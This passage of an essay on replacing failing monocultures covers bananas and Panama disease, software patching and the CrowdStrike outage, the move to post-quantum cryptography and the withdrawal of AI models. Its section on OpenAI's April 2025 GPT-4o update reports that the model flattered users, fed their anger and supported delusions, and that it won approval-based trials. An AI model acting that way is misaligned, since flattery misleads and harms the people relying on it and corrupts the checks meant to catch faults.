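
Jamaica also had a different customer, Britain. A 1932 trade agreement had favored bananas from the British Empire, so most of the island's exports went to Britain, where the Ministry of Food became the only importer after the Second World War. In 1947 the ministry approved Lacatan, which US buyers had turned down in the 1920s. By 1953 Jamaica had 40,000 hectares of bananas.

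No breeder had improved Lacatan in the meantime. The British banana expert Norman Simmonds thought it barely acceptable in every respect except disease resistance, and the average Lacatan sold in England was worse than the average Gros Michel because of rot in transit. Even so, a sole importer could accept somewhat poorer fruit, whereas a US company that switched alone would have had to sell its Lacatan beside a rival's Gros Michel. Simmonds also thought consumers could probably be taught to accept a slightly different banana, which is roughly what happened.

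### From bunches to boxes

Standard Fruit was smaller than United Fruit and ran out of options sooner. By the late 1940s it was losing 10 to 15% of its productive land each year, a rate that would halve a plantation in four to seven years. In 1947 its executives decided to lease 7,500 hectares in Honduras for flooding, but they stopped the experiments in the early 1950s because the work was too expensive. They then committed to finding a resistant variety.

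Standard Fruit had been testing candidates since the mid-1940s and settled on Giant Cavendish, which yielded more than the other Cavendish variety it tried and withstood wind better. The right temperatures and a dose of ethylene gas solved the ripening problem. Bruising was harder to prevent, and US buyers rejected many early shipments or demanded discounts. The company therefore stopped shipping whole bunches and packed the fruit in cardboard boxes before it left the plantation. It eventually converted all its land to Giant Cavendish, ahead of United Fruit.

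The new banana therefore had to be handled and shipped differently. On a modern plantation, Ploetz writes, overhead cables carry the bunches from the field to a packing plant, where workers cut them into smaller clusters, wash off the sticky sap, spray the fruit with fungicide and box it. Gros Michel had needed none of this, and shops often received it still on the stalk.

United Fruit held out longer because its older managers thought giving up Gros Michel would betray the company's quality standards. Between 1950 and 1960 its annual profit fell from $66 million to $2 million because of Panama disease, rising costs, legal trouble and a surge of fruit from Ecuador. In 1959 a new chief executive, Thomas Sunderland, noted that the disease was costing millions of dollars a year and ordered more Cavendish. The next year the research department stopped its work on Gros Michel and tested which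 Cavendish varieties could travel in boxes. By 1965 all of the company's Central American plantations grew resistant varieties.

One of these was Valery, which the botanist Otto Reinking had collected in Saigon in 1925 while traveling for the company's breeding program. United Fruit had therefore known of a usable substitute for about 35 years before it decided to switch. The rollout took six years, about as long as Jamaica's recovery after 1947. Nearly all of the 55 years between the first recommendation and the completed change passed before the company's leaders ordered it.

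Ploetz estimates the losses from Panama disease up to 1960 at about $400 million, or at least $2.3 billion in 2000 dollars. The estimate includes the cost of establishing plantations but leaves out unemployment, abandoned villages and lost income, so the region as a whole lost more.

### Cavendish and tropical race 4

Once the trade had a resistant banana, research on Panama disease fell sharply, and the companies turned to leaf diseases. Cavendish grew for decades in soils where Gros Michel had died, and some experts concluded that the fungus could not evolve to attack it. But Cavendish had been exposed there only to the strains already in the Americas.

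According to *Chiquita sees banana breakthrough with breedable Cavendish* (Gutiérrez, 2026), a new strain, tropical race 4 (TR4), was first detected in Taiwan in the late 1960s. That was only a few years after United Fruit had finished converting. Researchers at the time thought Taiwan was one of several places where cool winters weakened Cavendish plants enough for the fungus to infect them. But in the early 1990s, new Cavendish plantations began to die in Sumatra and mainland Malaysia, where it is warm all year. Ploetz suspects in hindsight that TR4 also caused the damage in Taiwan. If so, growers had misread a warning more than twenty years earlier.

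The fungus has continued to spread, reaching Africa in 2013, Colombia in 2019, Peru in 2021 and Venezuela in 2023. Ecuador, the world's largest exporter, suspected an outbreak on a seven-hectare farm in September 2025 and confirmed it in December, according to *Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense Tropical race 4 is officially confirmed* (2026) from EPPO, the plant-health organization for Europe and the Mediterranean. The government declared the outbreak contained.

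In July 2026 inspectors confirmed a second case, on a property that borders the first farm (Espinoza Gutiérrez, 2026, *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan*). There were still two confirmed cases in late September. Workers have covered the affected ground with tarpaulins to keep soil from moving, but growers fear that El Niño floods will wash it onto farms downstream. When the local newspaper Diario Correo asked how large the affected area was, the plant-health agency's provincial office said its staff were not authorized to comment, which makes the claim of containment hard to check.

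Panama, where the early epidemics gave the disease its name, was still practicing its response to a first case of TR4 in July 2026, according to Newsroom Panama's *Fungus That Threatens Banana Plantations* (2026). In Asia, EPPO published first reports that year from Nepal, where researchers had found TR4 in 2024, and from Bangladesh, where plants had shown symptoms in early 2025. Because international notices can come more than a year after detection, the known distribution of the disease is always somewhat out of date.

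TR4 threatens far more than exports. By Ploetz's figures, Cavendish made up 41% of all bananas grown, and more than two thirds of that was eaten in the countries that grew it. TR4 also attacks plantains and many other local types, and the susceptible kinds account for more than 80% of world production. A family that grows plantains on its only plot could not move to clean land, as the export trade used to.

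### The present candidates

When Ecuador confirmed its first outbreak, FreshPlaza's *Fusarium TR4 phytosanitary alert in Ecuador triggers emergency protocols* reported that no resistant commercial varieties were available. That fairly describes the export trade, though some growers in Asia have used partly resistant bananas for years. Three groups of candidates are the furthest developed.

| Candidate | Resistance to TR4 | Approval | Expected date |
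|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese selections of Giant Cavendish | Partial | No genetic modification, so no special approval needed | Already in limited use |
| QCAV-4, a genetically modified Grand Nain | High in Australian field trials | Australia, 2024, for growing and eating | None announced |
| Chiquita's Yelloway varieties | Resistant prototype, Yelloway One | Conventional breeding, so no special approval needed | 2028 to 2030 |

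The Taiwan Banana Research Institute found its selections by planting large numbers of slightly varying Cavendish plants in infested fields and multiplying the survivors. Even the best selections lose 5 to 15% of plants in each growing cycle. Taiwanese farmers can tolerate this because they replant every year. Elsewhere, growers let the same plants sprout again for several cycles. After five cycles at those rates, 23 to 56% of the original plants would be gone. An exporter could replant more often, at extra cost.

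The Queensland University of Technology made QCAV-4 by adding a resistance gene from a wild Southeast Asian banana to Grand Nain. The university has treated it as a reserve for Australian growers in case TR4 can't be contained. It is probably the most dependable of the three against the disease. However, exporters would need approval in each country where they grew or sold it, and shoppers would have to accept it. Ploetz doubted in 2005 that Europeans would soon accept a genetically modified banana.

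Yelloway is a joint venture between Chiquita, the successor to United Fruit, and the Dutch technology company KeyGene. Its 2024 prototype, Yelloway One, resists TR4 and partly resists black Sigatoka, a leaf disease that growers now control with heavy spraying. In October 2026 the venture announced Yellowdish, a Cavendish breeding line. Chiquita's *Yellowdish, The Fertile Cavendish Breeding Line* (2026) describes it as fully fertile. Ordinary Cavendish is sterile, so breeders could not use it as a parent. The venture has already crossed Yellowdish with its resistant varieties.

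The dates look optimistic. In the 1960s breeders needed about three years to produce and test one generation of parent plants, and although genetic tools have since made selection faster, a banana still has to grow and fruit before anyone can taste it. A new variety also needs trials in many countries, because a banana that resists disease in one country can fail in another, as I.C.2 did. A form of Cavendish that Australian researchers had irradiated resisted the local fungus in Queensland but succumbed in a test plot in Taiwan. If exporters took six years to replant, as United Fruit did, a variety released in 2030 would not replace Cavendish until about 2036.

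Buyers' expectations again limit the choice of a replacement, but they are now based on Cavendish. Peter Stedman, Chiquita's sustainability director, told Gutiérrez that it is "the standard that people are expecting" and doubted that consumers would accept a resistant banana that looked or tasted different. Growers also judge new varieties against Cavendish. After the switch, United Fruit's scientists bred a banana with fruit like Gros Michel's that resisted both Panama disease and Sigatoka. The company would have welcomed it in the 1920s, but now considered it too tall and too low-yielding compared with Cavendish. In 1984, after 25 years without a marketable variety, the company gave its breeding program to a Honduran foundation.

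### One clone or several

Cavendish accounts for more than 99% of banana exports, so the first substitution left the trade as uniform as before. The substitution also depended on diversity that the trade had done nothing to maintain in its own fields. Farmers in Southeast Asia had developed Cavendish bananas over centuries, and most of the roughly 1,000 known banana varieties are grown for local use.

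The Taiwanese selections and QCAV-4 would do little to make export bananas more diverse. Each is a Cavendish banana that differs from the present one mainly in its resistance to Panama disease. If exporters switched entirely to one of them, they would again depend on a single clone, and any disease that affects all Cavendish plants could still attack it. With QCAV-4, they would also rely heavily on a single added gene, which a new strain of the fungus might overcome.

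Yellowdish offers more because a fertile parent can produce many different offspring. Chiquita could release several that look alike in the shop but have different resistance genes, similar to Niigata's blend of Koshihikari rice lines. But each additional variety needs its own trials and possibly its own ripening schedule, and growers will tend to choose whichever yields the most. Unless buyers or governments pay for the extra work, Chiquita will most likely pick the best cross and plant it everywhere. Even then, a working breeding line would leave the trade better prepared than it was in 1965, because breeders could start on the next replacement before the new clone failed.

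## Software and cryptography: automatic updates and prepared replacements

A software company can copy a corrected program for almost nothing and send it around the world in minutes, so it avoids shortages like the lack of seed that delayed the recovery of US corn. Unlike banana buyers, its customers seldom object to the replacement, because a patched program usually looks and works as it did before. But somebody has to install the patch, and in the early 2000s many people put this off for months.

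### Worms that exploited flaws already patched

The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected computers through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database program. The security researcher David Litchfield had found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch that month, so owners had about six months to install it. Many did not know they needed to, because other companies had built a version of SQL Server into their own products.

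Once the Slammer worm was released, it was too late to install a patch. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts the worm's early doubling time at 8.5 seconds, and it reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. It spread so fast because it fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, whereas Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer.

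An infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second on average. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, that rate gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the measured figure. If half the owners had installed the patch, the doubling time would have risen to about 17 seconds. The patch would have protected their own machines but given the other owners no useful extra time to respond.

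Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. Moore and colleagues found that this relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected nearly every machine it could. The operators could block the traffic safely because Slammer happened to use a channel that carried little else of importance. If it had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, the filters might have done more harm than the worm. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone led to canceled flights, put some cash machines out of action and disrupted an emergency call center in Bellevue, Washington.

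People had less time to patch before Blaster, the next big worm. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw, which affected four versions of Windows, on July 16, 2003. At least three groups published attack code within a week, and the worm appeared on August 11, 26 days after the patch, according to RCPmag's *Blaster Worm Exploits RPC DCOM Vulnerability* (2003). Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, so releasing a patch starts a race between the people installing it and the people writing an attack.

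Blaster's author also targeted the repair system by programming infected machines to flood Microsoft's Windows Update website with traffic from the following Saturday. But the worm used an address that only forwarded visitors to the real site, so Microsoft could shut that address down and keep the service running. Someone else then released a second worm that removed Blaster and tried to install the patch. This was fast replacement of a sort, but nobody had agreed to it, and the second worm's traffic also overloaded networks. In *The Blaster Worm*, Bailey, Cooke and colleagues (2005) estimated that at least 100,000 systems were infected and found the worm still circulating two years later, despite Microsoft's removal tool.

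With both worms, people had found the flaw and written a patch before any machine failed. Only the rollout was late, so Microsoft set out to speed it up.

### Monthly patches and automatic updates

In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing most security patches together on the second Tuesday of each month. This let companies plan their testing but delayed some finished patches by a few weeks. Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, urged people to turn on automatic updating. It also turned on the built-in firewall, which blocks unsolicited connections like the ones Blaster made. The firewall protected machines even against unpatched flaws, so faster replacement was not the only reason such worms declined.

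In September 2003, Geer and colleagues called for fewer computers to run Windows. Microsoft instead improved how it repaired those computers, and Windows remained the dominant system on PCs.

Even so, companies were slow to install patches. Gerhard Eschelbeck of the security firm Qualys measured how long its customers took to fix half the machines that had a given critical flaw. In *The Laws of Vulnerabilities*, he put this half-life at 30 days in 2003. At that rate, about 55% of machines would still have been vulnerable when Blaster arrived. By 2005 the half-life had fallen to 19 days for machines facing the Internet, but was 48 days for those inside company networks. Qualys repeated the study in 2009 and again got a half-life of about 30 days. These companies paid for security scans, so others were probably slower.

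Automatic updating helps most on home computers, where nobody has to test the patch first, but it may still leave machines exposed. In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Nappa, Johnson and colleagues followed patches for ten popular programs on 8.4 million computers. For the typical flaw, at most 14% of vulnerable machines had the patch when attack code came out. Several programs on one machine could also contain the same faulty code, so a user who updated one might still be exposed through another.

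In 2017, the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments, even though Microsoft had released a patch 59 days earlier for the flaw the worm used. It stopped spreading mainly because a researcher registered a web address that the worm checked before attacking, without knowing that this would stop it.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

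A system that delivers repairs quickly can deliver faults just as quickly. CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that companies install to detect attacks. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file of new detection rules that made Windows crash. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had been affected, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. That averages about 109,000 machines a minute, compared with roughly 7,000 a minute for the Slammer worm over its first ten minutes.

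Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. But airlines, hospitals and banks relied on many of them, so the outage did far more damage than would be expected from such a small share. A component can be rare overall and still be nearly universal where its failure matters most.

Falcon's rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. The July file was the first to use the 21st, and Falcon tried to read it from memory it should not have accessed. Because this part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the computer. CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Those tests accepted any value for the 21st item, so they did not check whether it was there.

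Even careful customers could not avoid the update. According to *CrowdStrike failure*, an article for IT managers, they could choose to run an older version of the Falcon program, but CrowdStrike sent the detection rules to all compatible versions automatically. The faulty file affected only Windows, so an office that also used Mac or Linux computers could keep some of its work going.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet downloaded it but did not repair those that had crashed. When a crashed machine restarted, it loaded the faulty file and crashed again, usually before it could download the correction. Technicians had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed that machine's own recovery key. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million machines would take about 1,000 years of full-time work.

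CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reported that about 99% of Windows machines with Falcon were online by July 29, ten days after the outage. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so this was close to full recovery. However, the figure includes machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines that technicians had repaired may have been lower.

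CrowdStrike now releases detection rules in stages and gives customers some control over when they receive them. If it had sent the July file to 1% of machines and waited for reports of trouble, about 85,000 might have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged releases also make everyone else wait longer for protection. A two-hour delay hardly matters if attackers need 26 days to write a worm, but it could matter a great deal if an attack has already begun.

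Microsoft released a tool within days that let technicians repair machines from a USB stick. It later added a feature to Windows 11 that can connect to the Internet and download a fix when a machine won't start. The feature is probably the more important change, because any future update could have a fault that testing misses. CrowdStrike kept most of its customers, and Falcon still had deep access to Windows and still received new rules automatically.

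Staged releases also do little against someone who has taken over the update system and is willing to wait. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had hidden a back door in updates to Orion, SolarWinds's network-management program. About 18,000 customers had installed those updates. The program kept working normally, so a trial on a few machines would not have revealed the back door. People who install every update promptly are safer from worms but more exposed to an attack like this one.

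### Twenty-five years to retire SHA-1

A cryptographic method usually takes much longer to replace than a program, because both ends of a connection have to support the new method. An extreme example is SHA-1, a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of a file. Signing software signs the fingerprint instead of the whole file. If attackers can make a harmless file and a malicious file with the same fingerprint, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the malicious one.

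Finding two files with the same SHA-1 hash should take about 2^80 operations. In 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu found a method that needed fewer than 2^69, or about 2,000 times less work. A successor, SHA-2, had been available since 2002, but the main web browsers kept accepting SHA-1 certificates until 2017, the year that researchers at Google and a Dutch institute produced the first such pair. The US standards agency, NIST, has set the end of 2030 as the deadline for removing SHA-1 altogether, 25 years after the 2005 result.

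This slow replacement worked because the attack also improved slowly. Cryptographers had twelve years between the discovery of the theoretical weakness and its practical demonstration, whereas seed companies had one winter between the first sighting of race T in the Corn Belt and the epidemic.

NIST also worried that an attack on SHA-1 might lead to an attack on its substitute, SHA-2, because the two have similar designs. In 2007 NIST opened a public competition for a new hash function, and in 2015 it published the winner as SHA-3, which works quite differently. SHA-2 turned out to be sound, and most systems still use it, with SHA-3 in reserve. The competition was expensive, but it produced a finished alternative before one was needed.

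### Standards for a computer that does not exist yet

NIST has since prepared a much larger replacement. Most secure connections depend on two older methods, RSA and elliptic curves, to agree on secret keys and to prove identity. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, could break both. Nobody has built one that large, but spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they have one. No later patch can make those messages secret again, so the replacement has to be in use years before such a computer exists.

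NIST (2024) released its first three post-quantum standards on August 13, 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures. Many large services have already adopted ML-KEM, and Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, lists Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage among the products that use or support it. The new signatures are much less common. Developers saw less reason to hurry with them because attackers can't exploit the older signatures until they are able to forge them.

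NIST's transition plan gives users several more years (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*). It deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*), which means NIST will advise against using them.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), so a breakthrough against one could weaken the other. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM and expected to have a draft standard in about a year. By October 2026 HQC was still under development, and NIST had no plans for another backup for key agreement, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026).

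For signatures, SLH-DSA is a finished backup to the lattice-based ML-DSA because it uses hash functions instead. But its signatures are 7,856 to 49,856 bytes long, compared with 2,420 to 4,627 for ML-DSA, which makes it a poor fit for small devices and slow connections. According to Bureaucracy Times, the National Security Agency (NSA) also does not allow it in the most sensitive US government systems. Those systems can use other hash-based signatures for software but otherwise depend on lattices.

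An engineer can also use two methods together. In a hybrid, two computers agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then combine them into a single key. An eavesdropper has to break both methods to read the messages, so adding the second method doesn't give attackers another way in, as adding a second operating system would. Hybrids send more data and require more complicated software. Major browsers already use them, so they have some standing diversity even though nearly all of them use the same pair of methods.

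### Two discoveries in late 2026

The new standards had an early test from AI on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking some of the lattice problems that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on. A group of outside cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and concluded that it is no practical threat. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need much less work and are already out of reach.

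The result worried cryptographers because they had expected the difficulty of attacking a lattice of this kind to rise very steeply with n, the size of its blocks. For a fixed number of blocks, the new attack needs only about n^(log n) steps, up to constants in the exponent, which grows much more slowly. The standards keep n at 256 and add blocks to increase security, so the improvement does not help attackers at present. But CIRG expects the attack to get better soon, and nobody knows whether a better version would threaten the standards.

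CIRG advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods far more easily. It also recommended hybrids and systems in which a method can be replaced quickly, and it urged NIST to standardize more designs based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. Ryan advised people already using the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because they were more likely to lose data through a mistake in a hurried change.

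On December 2, US agencies announced a second discovery. AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, which the new standards are meant to replace. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

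On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to switch their own systems several years from now, but will do so in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

The affected methods have not been named. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects guesses about which they are. Several well-informed people suspect a widely used type of elliptic curve with 256-bit keys, but none has published evidence. Secrecy gives defenders time because attackers don't know where to look, but it also makes it hard for an ordinary company to decide which systems to replace first.

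Fortunately, a substitute was ready. NIST had spent years developing standards to protect against quantum computers, and these happen to protect against a weakness that AI found first. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in the standards and urged organizations to adopt them faster. Soghoian reports that NIST also plans to retire the old methods earlier than scheduled.

Automatic updates will carry out much of the switch to post-quantum cryptography. About 70% of British Internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, Martin reports, and people whose devices update themselves will get it without doing anything. That figure probably overstates progress, because it refers to encryption, and most systems still prove their identity with older signatures. If the secret weakness makes those signatures easier to forge, a connection could have post-quantum encryption and still lead to an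 impostor. Old equipment that never receives updates will not switch until someone replaces it.

Soghoian worries that companies will rush the change and take down important systems, and CrowdStrike's outage is a good reason to take this seriously. But a company that can switch encryption methods easily has less need to rush. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this agility the real measure of readiness, more than confidence in any one algorithm. An agile company can adopt HQC when the standard is finished, or abandon lattice-based encryption if the attack improves.

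AI can also identify bad substitutes before anyone depends on them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company's researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. No working product used HAWK, so nobody had to replace it. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was still choosing its new ones. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI might defeat all the hard problems on which such methods could be based, which would leave nothing to switch to.

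This testing may now slow. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA had shut down the two companies' cryptography research and proposed rules for future work. A short halt could keep dangerous methods from leaking, but if it goes on for long, it would also stop two of the most capable groups from checking the standards that everyone is hurrying to adopt.

### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

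AI is also changing the older race between patches and attacks. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Their letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), also argued that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up for years, so decisive action could leave the digital world much more secure.

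Defenders are finding more software flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that over 100,000 were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so they are exploiting about twice as many flaws as before.

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any full year before 2026, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Microsoft bundles its patches, so Windows users did not need to install 1,400 of them separately. One advantage of uniformity is that a single company with a large staff can repair a great many machines at once. But a larger bundle can also go wrong in more ways.

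Small projects have no such staff. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4%, which should rise because some of the reports are recent. Until a reported flaw is fixed, though, any attacker who finds it independently can exploit it.

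Attackers were already getting faster before the models of 2026. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), from Google's security business Mandiant, put the average time from patch to attack at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and five days for 2023. The table shows how this affects machines that install patches at different speeds. It assumes that a fixed fraction of the unpatched machines install the patch each day.

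| Time for half the machines to install a patch | Still vulnerable after 26 days, as with Blaster | Still vulnerable after 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 55% | 89% |
| 7 days | 8% | 61% |
| 1 day | Almost none | 3% |

A company that patches half its machines in a week would have been fairly safe from Blaster, but most of its machines would be exposed to an attack that arrives after five days. To protect them, the company would have to install the patch almost immediately, which leaves little time to test it. Even that is too slow for some flaws. By VulnCheck's count, attackers exploited nearly a third of the flaws on its list for the first half of 2025 on or before the day they became public.

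AI can also replace a whole program instead of patching it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated Bun, a tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Claude translated about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

Rewriting a program in Rust can remove a whole class of flaws, including ones that nobody has found, whereas a patch normally removes one. The Slammer and Blaster worms both worked by making a program write more data into a block of memory than the block could hold. In ordinary Rust code, this kind of error may still crash the program, but it doesn't give an attacker control.

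Bun was a favorable case for a fast rewrite because its creator knew the program well and engineers could compare the new version's behavior with the old one's. Many older programs have few tests and nobody left who understands them. A rewrite can also introduce new errors, so it is riskier for users than a small patch. The 11 days cover only the writing. Everyone who runs the old version still has to install the new one, and AI has shortened that stage much less.

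## How AI models have been withdrawn and replaced so far

The provider of a hosted AI model can replace a faulty version for everyone within hours, because customers have nothing to install. But customers then need to retest the products they have built on the model. These products depend on prompts, the written instructions that engineers adjust until the model does what they want, and a new model can respond differently to the same prompt. Some products also let the model operate other software or run agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and these uses need retesting too. If a company has 40 such products and retesting each one takes an engineer three days, four engineers would need 30 working days.

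Some customers pin a version, which means they request a particular dated release instead of the newest one. Pinning protects them from a bad update, but a customer who has pinned a faulty version keeps the fault until somebody changes the setting or the supplier shuts that version down. Every operator of an open-weight model likewise keeps a faulty version until they replace it, and the maker can't shut it down.

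### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one reversal in unusual detail. In April 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which had received five major updates in about a year. The latest update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a change to its single default personality could reach many of them almost at once.

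OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update's automated behavior tests generally looked good, and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were positive.

After its outage, CrowdStrike began trying updates on a few users first. This works well for catching crashes but badly for catching flattery, which users may enjoy. OpenAI's update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI used the same kind of ratings to judge its trials. A model that had learned to win approval could therefore be expected to do well in those trials.

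The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. This change quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. On Tuesday Sam Altman posted that all free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow, "hopefully later today" (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*). The episode lasted about five days, roughly three of which passed before the problem was clear.

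OpenAI traced the fault almost immediately because it only had to identify the update responsible, but it took longer to understand why the update had caused the fault. It first said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. On May 2, it added that several changes had each looked beneficial but together may have made the model sycophantic, and it described this as an early assessment. A company can therefore roll back a model before it has a full diagnosis, provided that the version it restores predates the fault.

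OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to seem subtle. It has since promised to announce even small updates, test for sycophancy, let behavior problems block a launch, and sometimes offer early versions to volunteers. The announcements could help with recovery as much as the tests, because a business whose chatbot starts behaving oddly has much less to investigate if it knows that the model has just changed.

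### A model that users wanted back

A few months later, OpenAI had trouble replacing a model even though the new one worked. When it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner and others because they had built their working routines around it. Within a day Altman promised that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and OpenAI soon restored it for them. It finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after its first attempt.

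These users judged the new model against the one they knew, much as banana buyers had judged Cavendish against Gros Michel. OpenAI could give in to their protests because it had no urgent reason to withdraw GPT-4o. If it had withdrawn the model because of a dangerous fault, the same protests would have pressed it to keep a dangerous model running. That pressure is probably strongest for models that people find agreeable, so a fault like sycophancy could be harder to notice and also make the model harder to remove.

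### The Pentagon's seven months

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because of a dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon had six months to phase them out (Ma, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic wanted to rule out the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for "all lawful purposes". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which could stop military vendors from working with it (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Hegseth said the six months were for Anthropic to hand its services over to another provider (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026).

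The military had no second model ready. Washington Examiner's *Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic* describes Claude as the only AI model in the military's classified systems at the time. Its uses included sorting and analyzing intelligence in Maven, a data platform run by the contractor Palantir. More than three months after the order, the Pentagon was still testing possible replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

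On September 10, after the six-month period had ended, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in an article that Prensa Libre carried as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude and puts it at about two months, but the dates allow for only about five weeks. The replacement took a little over seven months from the order.

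The courts did not decide the pace of replacement. On August 27 a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), but the ruling left the military free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The government had also designated Anthropic a risk under a second law, and a month later an appeals court upheld that designation (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*), with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

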